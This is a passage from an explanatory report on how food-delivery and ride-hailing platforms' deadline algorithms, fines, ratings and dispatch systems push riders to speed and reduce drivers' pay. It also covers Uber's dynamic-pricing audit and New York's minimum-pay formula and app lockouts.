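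A rider in Shanghai told the magazine that he rode against the traffic on almost every order, which saved him about five minutes each time. Another estimated that he would deliver half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic rule. A Meituan rider described waiting at a red light next to another rider, who set off a few seconds before it changed and was hit and killed by a speeding vehicle. The Meituan rider didn't stop, because his own order was about to be late.

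Customers could also become angry before an order was late according to the rider's app. One rider compared phones with a customer and found that the customer's app showed a time ten minutes earlier than his own. A screenshot in the article shows a wider gap, with 19:12 for the customer and 19:45 for the rider.

### How fast trips can shorten the next deadline

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had studied delivery riders since 2017, told Lai that the times were falling because riders hurry to avoid penalties for lateness, which adds more and more "short-duration data" to the platform's records. The software trains on those records, which show riders getting faster, and shortens the deadlines again.

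A simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose an order spends 12 minutes at the restaurant and then travels 3 km. At 20 km/h, with an unhurried five-minute handover, the order takes 26 minutes. At 40 km/h, with a dash upstairs that takes 3.5 minutes, it takes 20 minutes, and nobody can do it faster. The first deadline is 30 minutes. Riders aim to arrive a little early in case the lift is slow, so they finish in 5% less time than they have. The platform then uses the recorded time as the next deadline:

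next deadline = 0.95 × current deadline, but never less than 20 minutes

The deadline falls from 30 minutes to 28.5, then 27.1, then 25.7. The first two cuts only remove slack, but the third takes the deadline below the 26 minutes that a careful rider needs. After five more cuts it reaches 20, even though nobody at the platform has decided that riders should go at 40 km/h. The engineers may even think the software is improving, because its predictions are off by 1.5 minutes at first and become exactly right once riders can't save any more time.

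A cushion between the prediction and the deadline can keep deadlines from shrinking. If the platform adds a little over 5% to the recorded time, the deadline stays at 30 minutes. The loss function can also provide this cushion. In the example with nine trips, counting late minutes three times as much put the estimate 21% above the median. Wang and Sun say that Meituan designed its loss function to push estimates earlier and to penalize lateness, which they interpret as pressure on riders to go faster. But a penalty for lateness normally makes estimates longer, because longer estimates leave fewer orders late. Deadlines shrink when the platform's cushion is smaller than the margin riders leave for themselves.

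Recorded delivery times can also become misleadingly short without anyone riding faster. Some riders told *Renwu* that they tapped "delivered" while still waiting for a lift, although they risked a fine if the customer complained. If the software trains on those times, it will underestimate how long the handover takes.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. They call a prediction performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it produces. Repeated retraining settles on such a prediction if, among other conditions, outcomes don't respond too strongly to the prediction. In the delivery example, the recorded time falls by 0.95 minutes for each minute the platform takes off the deadline. That response is just weak enough for the deadline to settle, which it does at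 20 minutes. Without the physical limit, the deadline would head towards zero. A stable deadline matches what riders do, even if what they do is dangerous.

A platform can break the loop by calculating the riding time from a capped speed:

deadline = restaurant time + legal route distance ÷ capped speed + handover time

With the cap at 20 km/h, the order in the example gets 12 + 9 + 5 = 26 minutes. If a rider finishes in 22 minutes by speeding, the riding time for the next order is still nine minutes. The distance must follow roads that e-bikes are allowed to use, or the deadline will again assume wrong-way shortcuts. If the handover time still comes from recent trips, riders who run up the stairs can shorten it. Wang and Sun recommend setting a minimum delivery time that optimization cannot undercut, and correcting past data for trips that broke traffic rules.

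### How much of the fall the loop explains

Several parts of the loop are well supported: delivery times fell, riders said they broke traffic rules to keep up, and models that make such predictions learn from past trips. The evidence is weakest for the claim that rule-breaking trips led Meituan's or Ele.me's software to shorten later deadlines. Sun Ping inferred this from her research with riders and programmers, and Wang and Sun inferred it from published descriptions of the technology. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) also describes a "vicious cycle", but takes it from *Renwu*. None of these sources compares deadlines before and after the software was retrained, with everything else held constant.

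Jin's account suggests that managers were directly involved. He remembered formal notices and cuts of 15 and 7 minutes. Software that retrains on recent trips would more likely change deadlines gradually and without an announcement. Managers may still have chosen the new limits after seeing how fast riders were. In that case, fast trips did lead to shorter deadlines, but through a decision that managers could have made differently.

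The 22-minute fall in the limit for 3 km was also too large for speeding alone to explain. Riding 3 km takes 7.2 minutes at 25 km/h and 4.5 minutes at 40 km/h, roughly the top speed of the e-bikes in *Renwu*'s investigation, so speeding saves less than three minutes. Adding the five minutes that the Shanghai rider saved by riding against traffic brings the total to about eight. Speeding saves more on bundled trips, since each order also waits while the rider makes other stops, but some riders were presumably already speeding in 2016. Much of the cut probably came from shorter waits or from a limit that had been generous to begin with.

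Better dispatch and denser orders could account for some of the shorter waits. Caixin reports that Meituan's food-delivery profit nearly doubled in 2019, which the company credited to denser orders and better dispatch software. When an area has more orders, a rider is more likely to be near the restaurant already, so even a 3 km delivery can start sooner. Having more riders helps in the same way. Huang Hao, an accounting professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, wrote in September 2020 that the growing number of riders was one reason for shorter limits, though he considered machine learning more important.

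Competition gave platforms a reason to use the time saved for faster delivery instead of leaving it to riders. Meituan's founder, Wang Xing, was already promoting an average delivery time of 28 minutes in 2016. A Meituan employee who recruited restaurants told *Renwu* that restaurants chose between delivery stations partly by how quickly riders turned up. Customers also came to expect faster delivery. One man in Shanghai used to wait about 45 minutes for his salad and watch a television episode while he waited. Once he was used to 26 minutes, he phoned the rider five times when an order took more than 30.

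Wang and Sun compare the platforms' position to a prisoner's dilemma. If Meituan and Ele.me both gave riders more time, neither would gain an advantage, and riders would be safer. But each would worry about losing customers to its rival if it acted alone, so both might keep their deadlines tight even if they preferred the safer outcome. Wang and Sun therefore want regulators to apply the same rules to every platform.

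A platform could test these explanations with its own records by dividing the length of each trip's legal route by the riding time available, which gives the speed the rider needed, and tracking the result from month to month. That speed would have risen if deadlines tightened because of the loop or competition between platforms, but not if deliveries became quicker through better routes and shorter waits. On the public evidence, the most likely explanation is that managers tightened limits to compete and riders' fast trips made the new limits look achievable.

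### What punctuality is worth to a platform

Platforms have good reason to avoid late deliveries but less reason to pursue speed for its own sake. In the Hangzhou data mentioned earlier, Wenzheng Mao and colleagues found that late deliveries reduced repeat orders far more than early ones increased them. Late and on-time orders may differ in other ways, so the researchers used differences in drivers' experience and local knowledge to isolate the effect of the delivery itself.

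They then simulated several dispatch algorithms. The one that maximized future orders produced more of them than those that minimized delivery time or delay. This is partly because the algorithms were compared on the measure it was designed to maximize. The more useful finding is that minimizing delay produced fewer future orders, even though lateness drives customers away. One reason is that a late order affects some customers more than others, so an algorithm that counts every minute of delay the same will sometimes rush an order for someone who would have come back anyway.

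A platform that minimizes delay may therefore be using a poor proxy for its own interests, even leaving riders aside. Correcting that proxy could spare riders some pointless rushing, but it could also put more pressure on them when they deliver to impatient customers.

The platform can also reduce lateness by promising a later time. In the example with nine trips, four would be late if the platform promised 28 minutes, but only two if it promised 34. Since early delivery gains little repeat business and late delivery loses a lot of it, the longer promise looks better. But a customer who sees 34 minutes may order from a rival that shows 28, and a study of repeat orders can't count customers who never placed a first order.

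Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, describe a system that Uber built to estimate how delays affect customers over time. Uber's own results are confidential, so the researchers demonstrate the method in a simulated market where an order counts as delayed if it arrives at least 20 minutes after the quoted time. In one test, the software could send couriers up to five minutes before the food was ready. This reduced the share of delayed orders by about 4 percentage points, and customers' value to the platform eventually rose by 5.8%. The gain was 0.9% in the first week and took 12 to 14 weeks to level off.

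A platform that relies on short tests could therefore badly underestimate the value of reliability. Comparing customers whose orders were late with those whose orders were on time overestimates it. In the simulation, that comparison put the gain at 61% or more, over ten times the true figure, partly because late orders differed from punctual ones in other ways. A platform that believed such an estimate would push for punctuality far harder than its own profits justified. The percentages are weak evidence about real diners, because the researchers chose how strongly the simulated customers react to a delay.

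Qiu and colleagues also show that a platform can improve punctuality by having more couriers available. In another simulation, 25% more couriers reduced the share of delayed orders by about 8 percentage points and raised long-term customer value by about 11%, without anyone riding faster. However, couriers then spend more time idle. If they are busy 75% of the time instead of 90%, the platform has to pay about 20% more per delivery to keep their hourly earnings the same. If it leaves the fee per delivery unchanged, couriers earn less per hour.

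## How pay, fines and ratings pass the deadline on to riders

A reporter for the Chinese newspaper *Legal Daily* followed a rider, Guo Kun, on a lunchtime trip in Beijing (Wen, 2022). Guo had 50 minutes to collect and deliver four orders. Collecting them took 12 minutes, including four spent waiting for a restaurant to pack the last one. He ran two red lights, rode against traffic three times and went over 50 km/h more than once, and he delivered the final order just in time. He said the platform deducts more for a late order than the order would have paid.

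A deadline changes how people ride only if something depends on meeting it. Guo was talking about fines, but a late rider can also lose good reviews and future orders. Pay per order rewards speed too, even when no deadline is close.

### Pay per order

Saving time earns a rider more money only if he can use it for another delivery. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2022) analysed the records of 100,000 riders who delivered in Beijing in late 2021 and drew on interviews with 15 riders for the same platform. Between 11 and 12 o'clock, orders ran at more than four times the hourly average. A rider who saves two minutes at that hour can put them towards another paid delivery, but in the middle of the afternoon he may just wait two minutes longer for his next order.

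The platform had two kinds of riders. Specialized riders belonged to a local station, earned a fee for each order and could not reject what the software assigned. Crowdsourced riders could refuse orders, and their fees depended on distance. The median specialized rider delivered 25 to 30 orders a day, at least 90% of them on time, while the median crowdsourced rider delivered 5 to 10, with only 50 to 60% on time.

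### What late fines cost

Riders can be fined for lateness even when they did nothing wrong. Seow and Zhang reported for the news agency AFP in 2021 that a Meituan rider, Zhuang Zhenhua, delivered a meal exactly on time. A glitch recorded him as late, and he lost half his pay for the order.

One estimate puts the cost of late fines at 7 to 15% of a rider's monthly income, which would be about 540 to 1,155 yuan at the average of 7,700 yuan a month that AFP gives. *Riders Gain Power to Block Abusive Customers as China's Delivery Reforms Grow* (Zheng, 2025) credits the estimate to a "China Instant Delivery Safety White Paper" without giving its publisher, sample or method. It describes fines as accounting for "7–15 percent of riders' monthly income losses", which could mean a share of their income or a share of the income they lose.

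The Beijing records allow a rough check of the estimate that riders lose 7 to 15% of their pay to fines. The share of pay lost is the share of orders that are late, multiplied by the fine as a fraction of the fee. If every late order cost half its fee, as Zhuang's did, riders would have to be late on 14 to 30% of orders to lose that much. Most specialized riders were late less often and would lose at most 5%, while a typical crowdsourced rider would lose 20 to 25%. The estimate is therefore believable for some riders, and for more of them if fines exceed the fee, as Guo said, but it is weak evidence about the average rider.

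Meituan and Alibaba's Taobao Flash Sale had abolished late fines by November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's National Trade Union Secures New Protections for Gig Workers* (2026), but service points can still penalize riders for lateness.

### Reviews, rankings and the threat of deactivation

For some riders, the fine for a bad review was far larger than the fine for a late delivery. Riders told Chen and colleagues that they were fined 50 to 100 yuan for a bad review if the platform's software assigned the blame to them. One said he needed about a dozen deliveries to earn back 100 yuan.

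Late orders are more likely to attract such reviews. In a survey of 2,569 Shanghai residents reported by Xinmin Evening News (2025), 6.9% said they would leave a bad review for an order up to five minutes late, and another 12.4% would do so at 5 to 15 minutes. If people did as they said and the platform always blamed the rider, a 50-yuan fine per bad review would cost riders an average of 3.45 yuan for each order up to five minutes late. The true figure is probably lower, since people don't always follow through and platforms excuse some riders. The residents blamed traffic violations on riders' lack of safety awareness (58.6%) more often than on the platforms' rules (46.0%), although 46.4% said they press riders to hurry when an order is late.

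Scores can also affect which orders a rider gets next. In the Beijing data, riders who were almost always on time averaged more than 35 orders a day, while those who were almost never on time averaged fewer than five. Several interviewees believed that the software gives punctual riders more work, and this belief gives riders a reason to hurry whether or not it is true. The records can't confirm it, because riders who deliver many orders also learn the shortcuts and the slow restaurants, which makes them more punctual.

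DoorDash ranks its riders as Silver, Gold or Platinum, based on how many offers they accept, how many orders they complete and how customers rate them. BINJ (2025), a Boston news outlet, reports that Platinum riders get priority for catering orders, where a 10% tip on a $300 lunch is $30. The Boston rider it interviewed was still Silver and delivered single portions of chicken.

A ranking can reward safety instead. Meituan grades riders on activity, service, contribution and safety, and the safety score has the most influence on assignments, according to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply to local legislators. Meituan restricts the orders of riders with low safety scores or requires them to take training.

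In the United States, drivers who deliver meals worry most about losing access to the app, which platforms call deactivation. *Do You Speed When You Dash?* examined 87 posts and 1,970 comments about speed from Reddit forums for delivery drivers. According to Wilkins in *A New Study Found Something Disturbing About the Way Delivery Workers Drive*, the main work-related reason to speed was the on-time rate, because too many late deliveries can lead to deactivation. One driver wrote that he would have to speed to be on time for about 75% of his trips. The apps also monitor speed, and drivers who kept to the limit often gave that as a reason. People who post about speeding on Reddit may not be typical, but their comments show that the same app can both reward and discourage speeding.

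Platforms dispute that their deadlines require speeding. Grubhub told Wilkins that its estimates assume drivers obey the rules of the road. DoorDash's *Correcting The Record On The Dasher Experience* says that its estimates include extra time and that it deactivates nobody for a single late delivery. Riders may not know how much leeway they have. In a safety trial with riders and four major platforms, Australian officials found that many platforms meant delivery times as estimates, but riders read them as expectations backed by penalties. The Centre for Work Health and Safety's *Road safety messaging trial with food delivery workers report* calls this a key issue. A platform could therefore remove some of the pressure by telling riders what happens when they are late.

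These pressures also wear riders down. *Life against algorithmic management* (Dong, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports a survey of 953 Chinese riders, who had a moderate level of burnout on average. Burnout was associated with rankings, punishments, customer feedback and restaurants' preparation times. Riders were surveyed only once, so the association may reflect exhausted riders judging the rules more harshly.

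### Offers that arrive on the road

Riders are also under pressure to respond quickly to new offers. Song and Fielbaum (2026) interviewed ten Uber Eats riders in Sydney, who receive offers while they are riding and lose the order if they don't check their phones. One rider said he often looks at his phone on the bike because he has to compete with other riders. More time per order wouldn't help him, since the offer would still expire.

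The study links six features of the app to three dangerous behaviours: running red lights, using a phone while riding and riding on footpaths. Competition for offers is one of the features. The others are:

- **Bundled orders.** The app sometimes sent a rider to the second customer first, and the first customer then messaged him about the delay while he was on the road.
- **Slow kitchens.** Waiting lowers a rider's hourly pay, so he rushes afterwards to make up for it.
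- **Bonuses.** Riders earn extra for completing a set number of deliveries within a tight period.
- **Customer reviews.** Riders worry that poor ratings will cost them future jobs.
- **Pre-orders.** Customers who schedule a meal expect it at that time, even if the restaurant is late.

Ten interviews can show how an app feature leads someone to take a risk, but not how many riders do so or which feature matters most. All ten riders worked for one platform in one city. Without a comparison group, the study also can't rule out that some of them would have run red lights in any job.

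*Risky business* (2022), an observational study by Oscar Oviedo-Trespalacios, Elisabeth Rubie and Narelle Haworth, compared delivery cyclists with private cyclists in Brisbane. According to their university, QUT (2022), 13 observers watched 3,401 people across five inner suburbs. Whether a cyclist was delivering food made little difference to red-light running, which is a reason for caution about blaming delivery work for it. The type of bicycle, the time of day and the road layout seemed to matter more, although riders for different companies also behaved differently.

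This result doesn't rule out an effect of time pressure. Private cyclists run red lights for their own reasons, and the delivery riders might have stopped more often if they'd had more time. In Suzhou, China, riders' red-light violations fell by 27.5% in under four weeks after Meituan began pausing the delivery countdown at red lights, according to Xinhua's *East China province steps up efforts to make life safer, better* (2026).

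### How riders pass orders among themselves

One way each Beijing rider could relieve the pressure was to post up to three orders a day to a shared list, for example if one was too far away. If another rider accepted the order within three minutes, it was his. Otherwise it went back to the first rider, who had to deliver it. This worked best when a colleague was already heading in that direction, and was least likely to work at lunchtime, when everyone had too many orders.

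Riders also asked friends to collect meals from distant restaurants, and station managers moved orders away from riders who had too many. Some riders logged off during the rush so that the software would stop adding to the orders they were carrying, even though they gave up work at the most profitable time of day.

The official remedy for slow kitchens covered only the delayed order. A rider waiting at a restaurant could report the delay twice and get six extra minutes each time, but the deadlines for any other meals in his box stayed the same. The riders interviewed didn't mention any extension for slow lifts, and one said he had sometimes climbed more than 20 floors because waiting for the lift would have made his other orders late.

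These riders described one another as friends, or even brothers and sisters, and one explained that they don't compete because the software assigns the orders. In Sydney, riders had to compete with one another for offers. Direct assignment may therefore remove one reason to look at a phone in traffic, though it also gives riders less freedom to choose. Chen and colleagues caution that riders who agreed to an interview may have been more positive about the platform than most.

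### Rewarding speed and neglecting care

A platform can easily count late orders, but measuring how carefully someone rides is much harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why strong rewards can backfire when part of a job is hard to measure.

In a simple version of their model, a rider divides his effort between speed, s, and care, c. How tired he gets depends only on the total, s + c. The platform pays him α for each unit of speed and nothing for care, because it can't measure care. If he moves one unit of effort from care to speed, he earns α more and is no more tired. He therefore puts all his effort into speed, however small α is.

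On a fixed wage, α is zero. The model assumes that people will do some work without extra pay, and this rider is happy to divide his effort however the employer likes. Suppose he puts in 10 units of effort and the employer values the result at s × c. If he splits his effort evenly, the result is worth 5 × 5 = 25. A reward for speed might raise his total effort to 12 units, but he would put it all into speed, and the result would be worth 12 × 0 = 0. The employer then does best by paying nothing extra for speed, even if it can measure speed perfectly. The model can therefore explain fixed wages in jobs where good measures of output exist.

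Riders don't abandon care completely, because they are the ones who get hurt. A rider gives up care only until the next unit of it is worth more to him as protection than α, the reward for speed, so stronger rewards gradually reduce his caution. The employer in the model wants both speed and care, but a platform that pays little for crashes has less reason to weaken its rewards for speed, even if it understands their effect.

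### When speeding pays

An example with invented numbers shows how much each reward contributes. A rider's orders take 20 minutes each and pay 5 yuan, and the fine for lateness is 2.5 yuan. At a lawful speed, 30% of his orders are late. If he speeds, each order takes 18 minutes and only 5% are late. His gains per order are:

avoided fines = (0.30 − 0.05) × 2.5 ≈ 0.63 yuan

extra orders = (2 ÷ 18) × 5 ≈ 0.56 yuan

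Speeding therefore earns him about 1.2 yuan per order, or 30 yuan over a day of 25 orders. If the platform abolishes the fine, he still gains 0.56 yuan per order, so his incentive to speed falls by only about half. In a quiet hour, when no other order is waiting, the fine is his only reason to speed. Replacing the fine with points makes no difference if he expects each late order to cost him 2.5 yuan in future work.

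Bad reviews could outweigh both. If each late order also cost him 3.45 yuan in review fines, the upper estimate from the Shanghai survey, speeding would save him another 0.86 yuan per order.

Against these gains, the rider has to set the chance of a crash. Leaving reviews aside, speeding pays as long as:

gain per order > added risk of a crash × cost of a crash to the rider

Suppose speeding causes one extra crash per 100,000 orders. The table gives the cost of a crash in months of pay, using the average of 7,700 yuan a month reported by AFP.

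| Cost of a crash to the rider | Expected cost per order | With the late fine | Without the late fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months' pay | 0.31 yuan | Speeding pays | Speeding pays |
| 10 months' pay | 0.77 yuan | Speeding pays | Speeding doesn't pay |
| 20 months' pay | 1.54 yuan | Speeding doesn't pay | Speeding doesn't pay |

Speeding pays unless a crash would cost the rider more than about 15 months' pay with the fine, or about seven months' pay without it. Abolishing the fine therefore changes the decision only if a crash would cost the rider an amount between those two thresholds.

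The table leaves out what a crash costs other people, such as an injured pedestrian or an insurer. If a crash costs the rider four months' pay and everyone together 20 months', speeding is profitable for him but a loss overall. Insurance that replaces his wages makes a crash less ruinous but also lowers his financial reason to slow down.

Few riders weigh the odds this precisely, and they are unlikely to learn them from experience. A rider who speeds earns an extra 30 yuan a day and has one extra crash per 100,000 orders on average, which is about 13 years of work at 25 orders a day and 300 days a year. In the survey by Dong and colleagues, 91% of riders had done the job for less than eight years. Most people who speed at these odds will quit before it causes them a crash, and they may conclude that it was safe.

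An hourly wage would remove the rest of the incentive to speed, because riders would earn nothing extra by saving time. Song and Fielbaum propose another way to do this, which they call an effective maximum speed, in *Apps pressure delivery riders into courting danger*, their article for The Week about the study. The platform would calculate a reasonable time for a rider to deliver an order and return to a busy area, and would not offer another order until that time had passed. The rider in the example would get his next order after 20 minutes whether he sped or not.

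They expect both platforms and riders to resist, because fewer deliveries per hour would reduce profits and earnings. The rider in the example would need 5.56 yuan per order instead of 5, an increase of 11%, to earn as much per hour at a lawful speed as he did by speeding without a fine.

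## How ride-hailing dispatch shapes drivers' time and income

Ride-hailing platforms also pay by the trip, but the pressure on their drivers comes from waiting between trips, when they earn nothing and still have to pay for the car and its insurance. Unlike delivery riders, they usually have one job at a time and pay no fine for finishing it late.

In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that the time drivers spend waiting for trips counts as work, as long as they are logged in and available. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led audit of Uber's pay, reports that Uber complied only in part and still pays only for the drive to the passenger and the trip itself.

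### Matching passengers with cars

The simplest dispatch system gives each request to the nearest free car. Suppose Ana is 2 minutes from one passenger and 3 from another, while Ben is 4 minutes from the first and 10 from the second. If the first passenger asks a moment earlier, he gets Ana, and the second waits 10 minutes for Ben, for a total pickup time of 12 minutes. A system that uses batch matching waits a few seconds to collect requests and then matches them together. It can send Ben to the first passenger and Ana to the second, which reduces the total to 7 minutes.

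DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, also began to consider where each trip would leave the driver. Zhe Xu and colleagues described the method in 2018, in *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms*. From past trips, the software learns a value V(s) for each combination of place and time, s. This is roughly what a driver who is there at that time can expect to earn from then on. In slightly simplified form, the score for giving trip j to driver i is:

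A(i, j) = Rⱼ + γ^Δt · V(s′) − V(s)

Here Rⱼ is the fare, s is the driver's current place and time, and s′ is where and when the trip would end. Δt is the time until then, and γ, which is slightly below 1, makes later earnings count for less. The software then solves:

maximize Σᵢ Σⱼ A(i, j) · x(i, j)

As in food delivery, x(i, j) is 1 if the driver gets the trip and 0 otherwise. Each driver can have at most one trip, and each trip at most one driver. *CoRide* (2019) describes several systems that combine an order's immediate reward with the value of the driver's future position in this way.

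Suppose two drivers are equally close to a passenger whose trip pays 30 yuan and ends in an area worth 45. One driver is in a quiet district worth 40 yuan, and the other is in a busy one worth 60. Ignoring the discount, the driver in the quiet district scores 30 + 45 − 40 = 35, and the driver in the busy district scores 30 + 45 − 60 = 15. The driver in the quiet district gets the trip, because the other will probably find work soon.

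The formula accounts for waiting, since a driver stuck in a quiet place brings in no fares. But it adds up the fares of all drivers, so the total doesn't change if one driver gets five trips and another gets none. It also takes the number of drivers as given. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the learned dispatch algorithm DiDi put into production in 2017 models dispatch from a single driver's perspective and ignores the routing of empty cars. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), who tested a newer learned dispatch system at DiDi, report improvements in matching efficiency and user experience.

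### More waiting cars, lower pay

A platform can shorten pickups by having more drivers waiting, however well its software matches drivers with riders. If n cars per square kilometre are waiting at random locations, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is 1/(2√n) kilometres, so halving that distance takes four times as many waiting cars.

In a hypothetical city of 400 square kilometres, passengers take 600 trips an hour. Each trip takes 15 minutes and pays the driver £8, and cars average 20 km/h. So 150 drivers have a passenger at any moment. The table adds the drivers who are waiting and those on their way to a pickup.

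| Drivers waiting | Pickup time | All drivers | Time with a passenger | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 minutes | 235 | 64% | £20.43 |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 280 | 54% | £17.14 |
| 225 | 2 minutes | 395 | 38% | £12.15 |

The platform pays drivers a total of £4,800 an hour in every row. Increasing the number of waiting drivers from 100 to 225 saves each passenger one minute and cuts each driver's hourly pay by 29%. Quicker pickups may attract more passengers, but the number of trips would have to rise by about 41% for 395 drivers to earn £17.14 an hour each again.

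Drivers also benefit from having some cars waiting. With only four waiting, pickups would take 15 minutes, and drivers would spend so long reaching their passengers that they would earn £15.79 an hour. In this city they earn the most with about 28 cars waiting. The platform has a reason to keep many more than that waiting, since customers like short pickups and the platform doesn't pay drivers for the time they wait.

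Binns and colleagues make the same argument about Uber, and point out that surplus cars also increase congestion, pollution and danger on the road. One driver they spoke to suggested that Uber could advise drivers which hours to work. This is probably feasible, since demand for trips is fairly predictable.

### What Uber drivers' own data show

People in the UK and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, used this right to request data from Uber on drivers' behalf. Researchers combined the records of 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data typically came in 40 to 45 files, and the researchers had to match fares to payments by timestamp because Uber had left out the trip numbers. A group of 15 drivers helped them decide what to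 measure.

Fares used to depend on time and distance, and Uber took a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023, Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London and extended it to the rest of the UK by that summer. The software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, so Uber's share changes from trip to trip.

Average pay per logged-in hour, adjusted for inflation, fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. If only pickups and trips count as working time, as Uber prefers, hourly pay fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Both measures are before fuel, insurance and maintenance. Dividing pay per logged-in hour by pay per working hour suggests that drivers were busy for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. The extra waiting would account for roughly four-fifths of the fall in pay per logged-in hour.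 In most months since 2023, drivers have spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

Badly paid newcomers were not simply dragging the average down. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Their average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. (Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one for all drivers, but it is smaller on these figures, perhaps because they didn't adjust it for inflation.)

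Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company has said, but its median share rose to 29%. It took more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others. Uber tends to take a larger share of expensive trips, which an average across trips conceals. If it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. The researchers estimate that what Uber keeps per hour of driving rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 after dynamic pricing was introduced. They don't say whether they adjusted for inflation, which was high between the two periods.

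Drivers also complained that they could no longer tell what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next. The model worked well for 2022 but failed completely for 2023. Trained on 2023 trips, it was accurate again for 2024. So experienced drivers' knowledge probably became much less useful at first, but drivers could have rebuilt it after the new system had been running for a while.

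The audit can't show that dynamic pricing caused the extra waiting. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recently taken on many new drivers, and that alone would mean longer waits under any pricing system. The sample is also small compared with Uber's 100,000 UK drivers, and drivers who ask a campaigning organisation to get their data may be unhappier than most.

Uber told TaxiPoint that it did not recognise the audit's figures (*Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). It said UK drivers had taken home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that each driver gets a weekly breakdown of what the driver and Uber received. Both statements are compatible with the audit. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or if they work longer hours, and Uber gave neither the number of drivers nor their hours. A weekly breakdown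 doesn't show drivers on which trips Uber took half the fare.

*Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that Worker Info Exchange's international arm filed the action in Amsterdam in September 2026 for drivers in seven countries. The group also objects to how Uber allocates work, which it says used to depend mostly on location and arrival time but has become much more complex. Oxera, an economics consultancy the group hired, estimates that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 and that their hourly pay has fallen by £3.44 in real terms. That is close to the audit's £3.14, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because Worker Info Exchange was involved in both.

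### New York's formula and the lockouts

New York City tried to make companies pay for waiting. Since February 2019 its Taxi and Limousine Commission, which regulates the industry, has set a minimum payment for each trip by dividing a base amount by the utilization rate, the share of drivers' logged-in time that they spend with a passenger:

minimum pay = (miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) ÷ utilization rate

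In an example from the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), drivers are logged in for two million hours and have passengers for one million. The utilization rate is therefore 50%, and a company must pay the driver $40 for a trip with a base amount of $20. Idle drivers make each trip more expensive, so the companies have a reason to keep drivers busy.

In practice, the city didn't use the latest rate directly. Each January it worked out the utilization rate for the previous year. If that was at least 53%, the formula used 58%. If it was lower, the formula used the actual rate from March onwards. A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes had a base amount of roughly $16 in 2024, so the minimum was:

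at a measured rate of 53% or more: 16 ÷ 0.58 = $27.59

at a measured rate of 52%: 16 ÷ 0.52 = $30.77

Slipping just below 53% would therefore raise minimum pay by almost 10%. Between May 2023 and April 2024 the rate was 53.3%.

A company can raise the rate by giving drivers more trips or by reducing the time they are logged in. Economists the city commissioned in 2018 expected companies to limit recruitment, line up the next passenger before a trip ended and encourage shared rides. But Uber and Lyft kept adding drivers, and shared rides fell by about 95%. In 2019 and again in 2024, the companies locked drivers out of their apps mid-shift.

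Suppose drivers are logged in for 1,000,000 hours in a year and have passengers for 520,000 of them, a rate of 52%. If the companies shut out idle drivers for 19,000 hours, the rate rises to 520,000 ÷ 981,000, or 53%. Drivers carry no more passengers and still spend those 19,000 hours waiting, but the minimum for the 30-minute trip stays at $27.59. Removing less than 2% of logged-in time from the count would save the companies about $3.3 million over 1.04 million such trips the following year.

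Bloomberg's reporters, in an account published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, say Uber and Lyft locked drivers out at practically every hour of the day, not just in quiet hours, when the companies had the clearest excuse. They say the lockouts often happened in areas where high demand had pushed up prices. Using six months of trip data, they estimated that each company had withheld millions of dollars in wages. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents drivers, put the loss at $5,000 to $8,000 a year per driver, according to the Brooklyn Eagle (2024).

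Uber and Lyft blamed the city's rules for the lockouts, and the formula did reward them for having fewer idle drivers. Competition strengthened that incentive, because drivers locked out of one app switched to the other and left that company with too many. But the companies could also have raised the rate by recruiting fewer people, which would have left existing drivers with more work. David Do, who chaired the commission, told a public meeting transcribed by citymeetings.nyc (2025) that the main purpose of the lockouts was to inflate the rate. The companies reached a deal with the city in 2024, but Documented's *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (2024) reported that lockouts were continuing that September.

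This is an example of Goodhart's law applied to a regulator's measure. The utilization rate described drivers' working lives fairly well until the companies' wage bill depended on it. The companies also controlled when drivers could log in, which determined what the city counted.

In June 2025 the commission fixed the rate for time at 53.3%, based on the last 12 months without lockouts, and added a separate rate of 68.5% for distance. Companies now had to pay drivers about $29.07 for the 30-minute trip, 5% more than in 2024. The new rules also require companies to give drivers 72 hours' notice before shutting them out for a day, and to let drivers who have logged in keep accepting trips for 16 hours, with a few exceptions. Each violation carries a $500 fine. Uber and Lyft objected that the city was interfering with how they run their businesses, and Lyft warned of higher fares and fewer rides.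 The commission replied that it had heard such warnings for almost seven years without seeing enough evidence that they came true.

Some drivers also complained, in comments on the commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025), that the rate per mile had fallen from $1.41 to $1.24. It fell because the formula now divides by the share of miles drivers travel with a passenger, 68.5%, instead of the smaller share of time they have one, 58%.

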